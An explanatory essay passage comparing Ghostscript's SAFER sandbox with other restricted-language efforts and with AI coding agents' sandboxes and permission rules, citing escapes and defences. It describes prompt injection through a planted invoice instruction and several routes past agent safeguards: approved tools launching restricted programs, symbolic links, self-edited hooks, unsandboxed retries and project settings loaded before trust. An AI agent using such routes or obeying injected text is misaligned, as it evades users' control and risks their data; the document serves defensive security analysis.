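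In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported using Claude to find more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. One was in Ghostscript, in a place that an earlier fix had missed. The same search would probably have found more flaws in the old versions too.

The way people search also affects which types of flaw they find. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory corruption because they could confirm it fairly easily, by watching for a crash or running a tool that detects such errors. A program that wrongly approves a file name keeps running with no obvious sign of a fault. The large share of memory errors among recent finds may therefore reflect how people searched as much as which flaws Ghostscript has.

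CVE numbers do not correspond one-to-one with flaws. Two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Malcolm (2026) noted in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* that the Ghostscript flaw did not appear to have a CVE number and that no release yet contained the fix. A count of CVE records would have missed that flaw. It would also include the file-name decoding error twice, because the incomplete fix received its own number.

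Not every flaw in Ghostscript is a failure of SAFER. Trail of Bits supplied files that trigger the six memory errors, but someone would still have to turn each error into a way past the file checks, which may be easy for some and impossible for others. Severity scores don't reliably show which flaws can be exploited. The device flaw that attackers exploited in 2024 has a medium score of 6.3 in OSV's record.

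Several working escapes from SAFER have been found since 2019, and even one is enough to show that people should not rely on it alone for hostile documents. The affected versions are more useful for judging the redesign than the number of escapes. The privileged-procedure flaw that Launchpad recorded in 2019 affected 9.x versions before 9.50, while the device flaw from 2024 affected only 9.50 and later. The font flaw affected every release before 10.08.0, according to VulnCheck, so the redesign neither introduced nor removed it.

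The escapes suggest that the redesign made some attacks harder. In 2019, a document that reached a privileged operator could use it to open files outside the permitted directories. In 2026, the document in pwn.ai's demonstration also reached a privileged operator, but it had to corrupt Ghostscript's memory before it could change the lists. Attackers who exploited mistakes in pipes or file paths didn't need to corrupt memory.

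## Have other restricted languages done better, including those for AI-written code?

Ghostscript's troubles may not be peculiar to an old C program and a language that wasn't designed for untrusted code. Developers of other languages have also tried to run untrusted code by restricting what it may do. Four well-known attempts are Python's rexec, PHP's safe mode, Java's Security Manager and the JavaScript library vm2. Python, PHP and Java have all dropped theirs. The maintainer of vm2 abandoned it in 2023 but later resumed work on it.

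### When the language outgrows the restrictions

Rexec was part of Python's standard library. Python's *Restricted Execution* describes its approach as a "padded cell", a limited environment that trusted code sets up for untrusted code to run in. The untrusted code calls functions by their usual names but gets replacements, much as a PostScript document under old SAFER got a different `file`. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used this system to run applets, small programs that came with web pages.

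The default rules of Python's *rexec* also resembled the ten lines in Ghostscript's start-up file. Restricted code could open any file for reading but none for writing. Rexec withheld only three built-in functions, because most of the others seemed harmless. It did have a list of permitted modules, which are libraries of extra functions that a program can load. It did not limit memory or processor time.

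Objects in Python carry information about how they work, and a program can sometimes follow it from a harmless object to a powerful function. Rexec's designers had blocked the routes they knew about, but Python 2.2 then introduced a new kind of class (a template for objects) that opened others. According to a message on Python's developer mailing list, the original restrictions treated changing a class's attributes as dangerous and reading them as safe, but the new classes allowed both.

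In January 2003 Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, made the rexec and Bastion modules stop with an error. His log entry (gvanrossum, 2003, *python/dist/src/Lib Bastion.py,1.6,1.7*) reads: "Sabotage rexec.py. It is not safe since the new-style classes." According to the manual, the security holes were "not readily fixable", and Python 3 left rexec out. Ghostscript's developers had made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when they added a way to exchange data with other programs without accounting for it in the replacement for `file`.

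The vm2 library has the same difficulty with JavaScript. It works with Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and runs untrusted code in the same process as the application that calls it. It separates the two with proxies, which are stand-in objects that check what the untrusted code does. The proxies have to cover every route from one object to another, and vm2's maintainers say JavaScript has so many that an airtight barrier is "extremely difficult" to build.

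After nine years Simek, who started the project, announced its end. Node had grown too complex, and someone had found an escape so complicated that "fixing it seems impossible". Simek recommended the library isolated-vm instead, which gives untrusted code a separate area of memory.

More escapes were reported after vm2's development resumed. heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported a critical one in January 2026, which Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* (2026) lists with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) followed in May. In late September, the threat-tracking site OffSeq recorded another critical flaw in the code that decides which outside modules a program may load.

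The maintainers of vm2 now tell users to expect more sandbox escapes. They still consider it reasonable for plug-ins from vetted authors if other protections surround it. It is convenient because an application can exchange objects with the untrusted code directly and quickly, whereas a separate process has to convert everything into a form it can send, and a container takes time to start. For code from strangers, the maintainers recommend using a separate process or container despite these drawbacks.

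### Too high up, and too much work

PHP, a language for building websites, had a safe mode that addressed a different problem. A hosting company might run a bakery's website and a florist's under one account on the same server, so the operating system gave both sites' scripts the same access to files. With safe mode on, PHP checked that a script and any file it tried to open had the same owner. The bakery's script could then open the bakery's files but not the florist's.

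The PHP Manual's *Safe Mode* calls it "architecturally incorrect" to solve this problem in PHP, but people did so because the alternatives in the web server and the operating system weren't very realistic. PHP can check only requests that go through its own functions. If a script starts another program, that program can open files without PHP's involvement, so safe mode needed further settings to limit which programs a script could start. When wez (2001) reported that safe mode had no documentation, another contributor replied that it was unsupported and "gives a false sense of security". PHP's developers deprecated safe mode in version 5.3 and removed it in 5.4.

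At first, Java's Security Manager restricted only applets, the Java programs that web browsers downloaded in the 1990s. It kept them away from files and the network while trusting programs already on the computer. Mullan (2021) recalls in *JEP 411*, the proposal to retire the Security Manager, that Java's first version had only eight packages of library code, few enough that their code could check with the Security Manager before each sensitive operation. In version 1.2, Java's designers extended the restrictions to all programs. Each would start with no access, and the user would grant specific permissions.

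The libraries then grew, and by the time of the final decision, Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, counted over 1,000 methods (named procedures) that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own permissions. For example, if a program with no right to read files asked for the local time, Java's library had to use its own authority to read the time-zone file. Java's developers had to review every change to more than a thousand such methods. Ghostscript's internal procedures also hold powers that documents lack, and several of its escapes came from procedures that did not guard those powers properly.

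The lists were hard work for users too. A developer who only wanted to limit a program to reading files from one directory had to turn on the Security Manager, which restricted everything else as well. The developer then had to find and grant every permission to write files or use the network that the program and its libraries needed, because there was no way to grant everything except reading. Mullan observed that granting all permissions was often easiest, and Mullan and Buckley found that most of the few applications that used the Security Manager did so.

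Java's maintainers said they were retiring the Security Manager mainly because of the work of maintaining it and its lack of use, rather than repeated escapes like Ghostscript's. They added that it could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. They deprecated it in Java 17, saw hardly any discussion of the resulting warnings, and disabled it in Java 24. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says a later release will remove the rest. For programs that need a sandbox, Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own restrictions.

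Ghostscript is unusual among these projects because its developers kept the restricted mode but moved its checks. Their task was easier than that of Java's developers in one respect, because a document needs access to a few files, while an ordinary Java program may need access to almost anything.

### A restricted language that people use every day

These four cases can't provide a failure rate. They are famous partly because they failed, and security databases record escapes but not the years in which a restriction held.

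JavaScript in web browsers is the best candidate for a success. People regularly open pages from strangers, and the programs in those pages very rarely take over the computer. A web page has no general function for opening files on the reader's disk, and can normally read one only if the reader selects it. vm2 has so much trouble with the same language in Node, where the application around the untrusted code often has full access to files, and a single unguarded object may give the untrusted code the same access.

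Attackers have repeatedly exploited memory errors in browsers' JavaScript engines, but the major browsers have a second layer of protection because they run web pages in processes that the operating system restricts. Browser makers also employ large security teams and send out fixes automatically, while Ghostscript has far fewer people working on it. The browsers' record supports running a restricted language inside another barrier and constantly repairing both, but gives little support to relying on the language alone.

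### Interpreters for code that a model writes

In some AI agents, the model writes a short program that may make several tool calls, rather than requesting them one at a time, and the surrounding software runs the program. Such a program is the closest counterpart to a PostScript document under SAFER, because a stranger's text may have influenced it.

Smolagents, from the AI company Hugging Face, is an open-source library for building agents that write Python. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* explains that the library runs the model's code in its own Python interpreter, rebuilt "from the ground up" and called the local Python executor. The executor restricts which modules the code can load, though developers can allow others. Hugging Face later updated it to check every value an operation returns and block dangerous ones, such as functions that start other programs.

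The company calls the executor a first layer of defence and warns that no solution will be entirely safe. For agents in real use, one of its developers strongly recommends running the code in a container or on a remote sandboxing service.

Researchers soon confirmed the need for that warning. *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), published in July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an escape that used modules and functions on the permission list to run arbitrary code on the host computer. Tenable's *CVE-2025-5120* lists version 1.17.0 as the fix. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) followed in September. The executor had not fully checked the special attributes that expose the inner workings of Python objects, much the same area in which Rexec had failed more than twenty years earlier. Version 1.21.0 fixed the flaw.

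JFrog noted that an attacker would first need a prompt injection to get the agent to write the malicious code, and the model may refuse. But the executor exists for cases where the model has already written harmful code, whether because of an injection or its own mistake.

Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is an interpreter for a limited part of Python. It is written in Rust, a language that prevents most of the memory errors that have affected Ghostscript. According to its documentation, Monty uses none of the standard Python interpreter's code. A program run in Monty starts with no access to files, the network or the computer's environment settings. The developer supplies each function it may call and each directory it may use.

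Speed is a large part of the appeal. Pydantic reports that *Monty* creates a new sandbox in 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 195 for a local Docker container and 1,500 for a remote sandboxing service. The longer delays would add up for an agent that runs hundreds of small programs. Pydantic says Monty makes it safe to run model-written code inside the developer's own process, a stronger claim than Hugging Face makes, but Pydantic also calls the software experimental and "not ready for prime time".

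Monty's use of Rust and a small language should remove many of the routes attackers used to escape rexec and vm2, but it doesn't make the functions that developers supply safe. If a developer gives the program a function that reads any file by name, an attacker can inject an instruction that uses it to read a private letter, even if Monty works as designed. The language may also grow, since Monty's developers promise only a "reasonable subset" of Python and users will probably ask for more. Monty was only at release 0.0.21, so even a spotless record would be weak evidence that the design can withstand determined attackers.

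### Taking the power away

All these systems restrict access to a capability that still exists somewhere in the software. In August 2018, as escapes from old SAFER accumulated, developers on a public security mailing list discussed removing the capability instead.

The mildest proposal was to stop other programs from passing PostScript to Ghostscript. The CERT Coordination Center published settings that make ImageMagick refuse PostScript and related formats. Friesenhahn, who maintains the similar program GraphicsMagick, pointed out that the center's original list of formats omitted two format names through which ImageMagick could read PostScript. Ormandy thought ImageMagick's automatic detection would not choose them, but the center's list now includes both.

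Uninstalling Ghostscript would make a list unnecessary. Replying to Ormandy, Friesenhahn called this the "fool-proof solution" but warned that programs built to use Ghostscript's library might fail to start, even for people who never opened a PostScript file. To prevent that, someone would have to replace the library with an empty substitute.

Perry Metzger suggested a middle course in a reply to Ormandy on 5 September. He proposed building Ghostscript without the features that SAFER blocked, since few people needed them and "you can't run what isn't there." Stuart Gathman objected that PostScript is a general-purpose language and can do anything to a computer that a program in C or Python can. Metzger replied later in the thread that this depends on what the interpreter offers. If its developers removed all input and output except drawing on the page, a document could still perform any calculation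 but could do little with the result. He added that it is much easier to check that a function is absent than to audit a sandbox.

Metzger had the stronger argument. The five-squares program needs only arithmetic, a loop and some drawing operators, none of which can open a file. A PostScript interpreter without file operators would have stopped many of the 2018 escapes, because a document that bypassed SAFER would have had no file operators to use.

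Removing the file operators would not have stopped every attack. Ghostscript must still read fonts and write the finished page, so it would still contain code for opening files. An attacker who corrupts Ghostscript's memory, as pwn.ai did in 2026, might reach that code without any PostScript operator. Print shops and conversion tools that legitimately use the file operators would also need a separate version. Artifex kept the operators and guarded them instead.

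PDF goes further than PostScript's restricted mode because it drops general computation as well as file operators. Nobody could run the calculations for a thesis on a printer by sending it a basic PDF. But a Hackaday commenter who had worked with one of PostScript's predecessors noted that the lack of a programming language helps when someone wants to skip pages, print them in reverse or process several at once. Page 40 of a PostScript document may depend on what the program did on pages 1 to 39, so an interpreter can't safely jump ahead.

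Adobe later made PDF programmable again by allowing files to contain JavaScript, for example to check what someone types into a form. Viewers that support it must again restrict what a document's code may do. A PDF reader is also still a complicated program that can have memory errors. The CERT Coordination Center's 2018 settings for ImageMagick blocked PDF along with PostScript.

### A few tools or a command line

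An agent's developer has a similar choice between giving it a command line, which can run almost any program on the computer, and giving it a few tools that each do one thing. *Autonomous AI Agents*, an analysis of smolagents by the security consultancy NCC Group, favours narrow tools. It recommends using Python written by the model only for calling tools, logic, arithmetic and handling text. For databases, websites and other services, it recommends that developers write specific tools with built-in limits rather than let the model load more modules.

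The office manager's forty invoices show how this could work. Suppose the developer supplies three functions, and the model writes this program:

```
for name in list_invoices():
    invoice = read_invoice(name)
    add_row(name, invoice["total"], invoice["due"])
```

The first function returns the names of the files in one folder, the second reads one of them, and the third adds a line to one spreadsheet. The thirtieth invoice contains the hidden instruction to send the other invoices to an outside address. A model that tried to follow it could not do so through these functions, because none of them sends anything. The model could still enter a false total, so the manager would have to check the spreadsheet.

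The ninth invoice is in Swiss francs, and the agent has no way to find the exchange rate, so it must leave the entry unfinished or ask for help. The developer could add a fourth function that takes a currency and a date and returns a rate. This is much safer than a general web search, because the agent could leak almost nothing from an invoice through a currency code and a date. But somebody has to foresee the need, write the function and maintain it, and the next batch might bring other needs, such as handling scanned pages, a damaged file or spreadsheets.

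With a command line, the agent could handle most of these itself. It could look up the rate, install a program that reads scanned text, and write a script to repair the damaged file. But an injected instruction could make the agent use the same commands to copy the folder elsewhere. The developer also could no longer read three short functions and know roughly the worst that can happen, because the agent could run any combination of the installed programs.

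The number of tools matters less than what each one accepts. A single function that accepts any command as text gives the agent a full command line. The short program above has loops, and could also have conditions and arithmetic, but it can access only what the three functions provide. Metzger made the same distinction in 2018 between what a program can calculate and what it can access. Narrow tools preserve much of an agent's ability to plan and calculate, and they suit repetitive work such as entering invoices. They suit a programmer's agent less well, because its ordinary work includes running programs that did not exist when the developer chose the tools.

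## Which of these lessons do agent permission systems follow?

Coding agents usually get a command line, so their developers restrict the commands. SAFER's history suggests five questions about the checks that enforce such restrictions. Can the restricted program access the check? Does every way of accessing a file go through it? Does it take effect before the program reads anything untrusted? Is it on by default? Does enforcement rely mostly on well-tested components?

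### How the makers confine their agents

Claude Code has both permission rules and a sandbox. Each rule allows a type of tool call, refuses it, or makes Claude Code ask the user. Claude Code checks the refusal rules first, then the rules that require asking, then the rules that allow the call, so a matching refusal always overrides the others. Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. Writing "you may delete anything" in a prompt changes what the model tries to do without changing its permissions.

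The sandbox covers the shell commands the model requests and any programs they start. macOS enforces it with a built-in feature called Seatbelt, and Linux with a tool called bubblewrap. By default, according to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can write to the project's folder and to a temporary folder reserved for that user. It can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user excludes them. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination against a list that starts empty.

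Anthropic offers three ways to share files with Claude Cowork's virtual machine: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. With the third, the office manager's agent could fill in the spreadsheet but not delete the invoices, though it might still overwrite one.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also runs commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can normally write only to the project's folder and temporary directories, and have no network access. Codex asks the user before it runs a command that needs more access. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still being tested in July 2026, in which the user marks each path as readable, writable or denied.

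ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables certain tools", according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), which means they stay off whatever the model outputs. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says the setting turns off agent mode and deep research, a feature for long research tasks on the web. The setting also stops ChatGPT from downloading files and limits browsing to stored copies of pages. An injected instruction in an uploaded file can still reach the model and spoil its answer, but it has fewer ways to send the user's data to an attacker.

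Most parts of SAFER have a rough counterpart in these systems:

| Part of SAFER | Closest counterpart for agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| File check in Ghostscript's shared core | Sandbox around shell commands in Claude Code and Codex | The operating system enforces the limits |
| Read list | Folders shared with Cowork's virtual machine | Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read almost everything by default |
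| Write list | Project folder in Claude Code and Codex | Codex also permits shared temporary directories |
| Control list, for renaming and deleting | Cowork's option to write without deleting | Codex's newer system counts renaming and deleting as writing |
| Lists that nobody can change after activation | Settings files that sandboxed commands cannot edit | Users can change Claude Code's lists during a session |
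| Operators that Artifex removed | Tools that Lockdown Mode disables | Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat |
| The option `-dNOSAFER` | Codex's full-access mode | Codex users can also choose it partway through a session |
| None | Lists of permitted websites | SAFER's lists cover files and devices |

Codex still lets commands write to the shared temporary directory by default, a permission Artifex has withdrawn from PostScript documents. Programming tools need somewhere to put temporary files, but Claude Code provides this with less exposure by giving each user a separate folder.

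### Out of the program's reach

A document that corrupts Ghostscript's memory can switch off new SAFER's checks. Agent sandboxes avoid this weakness because the operating system stores and enforces their limits, so a command that corrupts its own memory doesn't change them.

Permission rules also run outside the model, but they are much weaker than operating system limits, which apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. Claude Code checks a command's text against its permission rules before the command starts. If a user forbids the command that deletes files but lets the agent run a project's tests, a test can still delete files because it is itself a program. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the NVIDIA team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, explains that an agent's software can inspect a tool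 call, but once the call has started another program, the software can no longer monitor or control what that program does. Attackers commonly exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one.

Old SAFER had the same weakness. It guarded the `file` operator, but a document could still open files through the output-file setting. In *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, the programmer Simon Willison calls lists of approved command patterns "inherently unreliable" and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* acknowledges that the prompt shown before Claude Code deletes an important folder is "a permission gate, not a sandbox".

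Claude Code's sandbox also has a deliberate way out. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside. Depending on the mode, the user decides, a second model decides, or the command runs immediately. If a user's rule allows the command in general, it also allows the unsandboxed retry without another prompt. Users can turn these retries off. Anthropic acknowledges that while they are on, a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click could get the controlling process to run something outside the sandbox.

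The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, including the program that carries the model's requests to its tools. No controlling process ran outside the virtual machine, and nothing on the user's computer could grant an exception. This design was close to new SAFER, which no document can turn off. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the controlling program out of the virtual machine and continued to run code inside it.

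Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits which files and websites the code can reach. This is plausible, but the protection now depends partly on how well Anthropic writes the outside program, which the first version didn't have. Anthropic also moved locally installed connectors out of the virtual machine, so they run like any other software the user installs.

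An agent can use a password without having access to it. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends keeping passwords in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends a request without the password, and the proxy adds the password before passing the request on. This prevents an injected instruction from making the agent reveal the password, though the instruction could still make the agent misuse the service.

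### Every route to a file

Claude Code's sandbox restricts only shell commands. Permission rules control the model's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages. If a user adds a folder of private letters to the sandbox's list of places that commands may not read, shell commands can't open the letters, but Claude's reading tool still can. If the user writes the restriction as a permission rule instead, it applies to the reading tool, and Claude Code adds it to the sandbox too. The two settings look alike, so a user could mistake one for the other and leave the letters readable.

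Some other programs that Claude Code starts also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. They include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, and local MCP servers, which give the agent extra tools. This is a little like old SAFER, where each operator had to check the list for itself. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole programming environment and everything it starts. Anthropic suggests much the same to users who want a single boundary around all of these programs.

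A sandboxed command might also get one of these outside programs to act for it. If a command could edit Claude Code's settings, it could add a hook, which Claude Code would later run with no sandbox. NVIDIA therefore says agents must be stopped from changing their own configuration files, even inside the project's folder. It says the user should have to edit the file by hand rather than be able to approve the agent's change with a click.

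Claude Code and Codex both follow most of this advice. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to the files that Claude Code loads its settings and code from, and the user cannot exempt one of those files without turning off all file protection. Codex makes its settings folder and the folder where Git keeps a project's history read-only, but its newer permission system lets the user override the protection of the settings folder.

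Symbolic links can also lead outside a permitted folder. A symbolic link is a small file that points to a different location, and most programs that open the link get whatever it points to. The office manager's folder might contain a link called `invoice-41` that points to the payroll records. If the software checks only the link's name, the file appears to be in the permitted folder, but the operating system opens the payroll records. For this reason, Anthropic warns developers to follow links to their destination before checking the path. New SAFER compares names as text without following links.

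Claude Code applies this lesson to its own settings. If a link appears in place of a protected settings file, the sandbox also blocks writing to the file it points to, starting with the next command. Codex likewise blocks writing to Git's folder when a project contains only a pointer to it.

A check on website names can fail in a similar way. The owner of a permitted name can point it to an address on the user's computer, where private services may be running. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's proxy used to connect to whatever address a permitted name pointed to, but since version 2.1.284 it has refused most local addresses. Codex makes a similar check, but OpenAI describes it as "best-effort" and advises anyone who expects this attack to add lower-level network controls.

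Willison has recorded cases in which researchers got past the restrictions on an AI product and the maker then patched the flaw.

### Before the agent reads anything

A print shop that uses SAFER finishes its own setup, then turns the mode on before running a customer's document. Anthropic's developers got this order wrong in several parts of Claude Code's startup.

A project's folder can include settings for Claude Code, and those settings can define hooks. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts the folder, but it used to read the project's settings first. If a programmer downloaded a stranger's project to review a proposed change, a hook the stranger had written would run before the programmer answered. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. It fixed each one by ignoring the project's settings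 until the user accepts the folder. It now advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet.

As with the planted files in Ghostscript's Windows edition, the developers had trusted a file because of its location, even though a stranger could have put it there.

Asking the user first doesn't settle how much a project's settings may do once the user says yes. A programmer may trust a project enough to work on it without wanting its author to loosen the sandbox. Claude Code therefore ignores certain settings when they come from a project. A project cannot turn off the sandbox's file protection and, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, cannot start a session in the mode that skips permission prompts.

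But a project's settings can still name commands that run outside the sandbox, unless an administrator or the user has set stricter rules. Until version 2.1.285, they could also re-enable unsandboxed retries that the user had switched off. Unlike old SAFER, which relied on timing alone, Claude Code also has to check which file each setting came from, because a project's settings take effect after the user has agreed to them and still come from someone else.

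Codex may open a folder read-only until the user trusts it. Codex cloud, the version that runs on OpenAI's servers, comes closer to the print shop's routine. A set-up phase installs the software the project needs, with access to the network and to any passwords the user has supplied. OpenAI's system then removes the passwords, and the agent starts work offline unless the user has allowed internet access. This order keeps the passwords away from the agent, but a malicious package installed during set-up could still read them by running before they are removed.

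### On unless someone turns it off

Codex comes closest to what Ghostscript has done since 2019. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the default mode applies the sandbox automatically, including on Windows. Users can remove the sandbox by choosing full access, which has the short command-line option `--yolo`. OpenAI's settings for its own staff, published in *Running Codex safely*, permit only the two modes that keep the sandbox on.

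Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. If a user turns it on but a missing component prevents it from starting, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has chosen a stricter setting.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Ghostscript's developers faced the same complaint when SAFER made real print jobs fail, and they kept the mode optional for decades.

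Claude Code instead starts in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. Anthropic made this the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to the others. The reviewing model can consider what the user asked for, which a file list cannot do. But it can misjudge an action, and Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

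Before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, people chose settings that resembled those of 1995, when users of PostScript converters turned off every restriction so that the converter could write one file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed all shell commands, and another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost the same in practice as allowing them all. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on.

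The figures show that many people will remove a protection that interrupts them, especially if one broad setting is easier than several narrow ones. The sessions in the 25% figure may still have had other protections. Refusal rules remain in force in every mode, and some people skip the prompts because they have already put the agent in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for that purpose.

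Cowork has a virtual machine from the start because its users are less likely to understand shell commands. Anthropic argues that a boundary should be "absolute and always-on" when typical users lack the expertise to judge exceptions. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is optional, and the company says most people don't need it. It doesn't affect Codex's network access, so a company that turns it on for ChatGPT still has to configure Codex separately.

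### Who built the parts

Ghostscript's developers wrote SAFER themselves, and its flaws were mostly in code that only Ghostscript used. Agent makers can use more software that others have written. Anthropic, for example, relies on Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. It also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a program's requests to the operating system, and gVisor, which handles most of those requests itself so that fewer reach the operating system.

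Anthropic reports that these standard components have all been dependable, while its own proxy failed. It concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself", because attackers have tested the standard ones for far longer.

The proxy's failure is weaker support for this than Anthropic suggests. The proxy checked the address as its rule required and let the files out because the address was approved. A well-tested proxy with the same rule would have let them out too. The reports about Claude Code's start-up are better evidence, because the fault was in new code that Anthropic had written around the sandbox.

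Age and wide use alone don't make a sandbox trustworthy. Ormandy called Ghostscript mature software in 2018 while repeatedly escaping from SAFER. Hypervisors and system filters have a stronger claim to trust because their makers built them to contain hostile programs, and cloud companies depend on them to keep customers apart.

Even so, Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers all share the computer's kernel, the central part of the operating system. An agent runs unfamiliar programs, and one of them could exploit a kernel flaw to take over the computer. NVIDIA therefore recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, and says the added delay is often small compared with the model's response time.

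How much a sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. Anthropic estimates that gVisor barely slows pure calculation but makes simple system requests take about twice as long. Programs that constantly open and close files may run 10 to 200 times slower, which would matter to a programmer whose tools open thousands of files. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds.

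A maker who borrows components also has a lot of code left to write. That code has to combine the user's settings with the project's, decide which commands go into the sandbox, and translate a list of folders into rules the operating system can enforce. Anthropic's documentation records several changes to this kind of code in 2026, including those to website names and project settings. These parts of an agent's sandbox most resemble SAFER, and they probably deserve the most suspicion.

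### Fixed rules and decisions at run time

Operating systems enforce fixed rules well, but some of an agent's limits depend on what happens during the task. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) divides the work between the Linux kernel and a supervisor, a separate program that watches the restricted one. The kernel enforces whatever the user can state in advance, such as which folders a command may read. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on later events, such as which address a program tries to contact. If neither can make a decision reliably, Sandlock refuses the request.

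Suppose an agent installs software for a project and then runs the project's tests. Only the installation needs the network. A single fixed list would have to allow or refuse network access for both steps. With Sandlock, the developer can have the supervisor withdraw network access when the tests begin. The kernel keeps enforcing the folder rules without involving the supervisor each time.

A program could get past a supervisor by presenting a permitted address, waiting for the check, and replacing the address before the operating system uses it. Sandlock's supervisor prevents this by copying the address, checking the copy, and using that copy to make the connection itself. Sandlock leaves checks on file paths to the kernel, which also opens the files, so it avoids the mismatches over file names that Ghostscript's separate checker allowed.

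Wang and Zheng measured how much Sandlock slows programs down on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, running Linux 6.18. Over 20 runs, Sandlock typically added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. The same command took about 44 times as long in a Docker container. In a heavier test, the database program Redis handled a median of 75,200 write requests a second over five runs under Sandlock's default fixed rules, and 75,500 without Sandlock. That difference is within the normal variation between runs.

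Decisions by the supervisor add more delay, raising the time for a short exchange of messages over the network from 20 microseconds to 55. This would hardly slow an agent down, because a single request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second. These results suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to run an agent's commands without a sandbox, at least on a recent version of Linux.

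Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's security checks, such as refusing to read a file outside the permitted folders, but these tested whether the rules worked, not whether a determined attacker could get around them. Sandlock also limits memory and the number of processes, which SAFER never did, though Wang and Zheng say Linux's own resource controls are stronger against a hostile program. They treat kernel flaws as out of scope and recommend a small virtual machine for services that run hostile code from many customers. Sandlock is about 7,000 lines of new code, so there is less reason so far to trust its supervisor than the kernel components it uses.

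## Can an agent's permissions be fixed in advance, as a document's can?

A supervisor like Sandlock's can change an agent's limits during a task, but someone still has to choose the new limits. Ghostscript's users rarely have to make that decision, because they can list nearly everything a document needs before the interpreter starts.

Anthropic writes that traditional software "follows predetermined code paths". An agent decides what to do as it works, so whoever sets its permissions may have to predict what it will find out.

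### Updating a library

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to update a project's charting library, a package of ready-made code for drawing charts, and to repair any tests that fail afterwards. The task might go like this:

| Step | What the agent needs | Could the programmer have named it at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and the project's list of packages | Read access to the project folder | Yes |
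| Download the new charting library | Network access to the public registry that distributes such packages | Yes |
| Run the tests | Permission to run the project's code and write temporary files | Yes, though not everything the tests will do |
| Look up a function that the new version no longer has, after eleven tests fail | Access to the library's own website | Only by guessing |
| Install a font package that the new version requires, whose installer downloads files from another site | Access to that other site | No |
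| Update the company's own reporting package, which turns out to work only with the old library | Access to the company's private registry, and a password for it | No |
| Rewrite the affected code and run the tests again | Write access to the project folder | Yes |

The programmer could have found the missing entries by trying the update by hand, but that would have meant doing most of the job. Allowing every website and giving the agent every password would have covered those entries, but it would also have allowed most of what an attacker might want.

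Another problem with the late needs is that the agent learns of them from text that other people wrote. The library's makers wrote the error message that sends the agent to their website. If an attacker had taken over the library, the message could name the attacker's website instead. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that honest and malicious reasons for wider access reach an agent through the same channel. New SAFER avoids this problem because the interpreter shuts down if a document tries to add a permission, but under the same rule the agent would have stopped with eleven tests failing.

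### A difference of degree

A document's needs were never perfectly predictable either. SAFER made legitimate print jobs fail, and in 1995 it broke converters whose users then had to lift every restriction. A newsletter that loads its pictures from an unlisted directory still fails. But the print shop can add that directory and run the job again, and next month's newsletter will probably keep its pictures in the same place. An agent's next task, however, may involve a different library, different websites and different passwords.

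Many agent tasks also fit within limits that someone set without knowing the task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve coding agents 89 command-line tasks, with and without a single strict policy. The policy permitted a fixed list of websites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Of the 89 tasks, 82 remained possible under this policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50, and the researchers found another permitted solution for 32. The other seven required something the policy forbade.

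Every agent's success rate fell under the policy, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. An agent that could otherwise do all seven impossible tasks would lose 7.9 points on those alone. The losses are also slightly overstated, because the benchmark's checks rejected some valid solutions.

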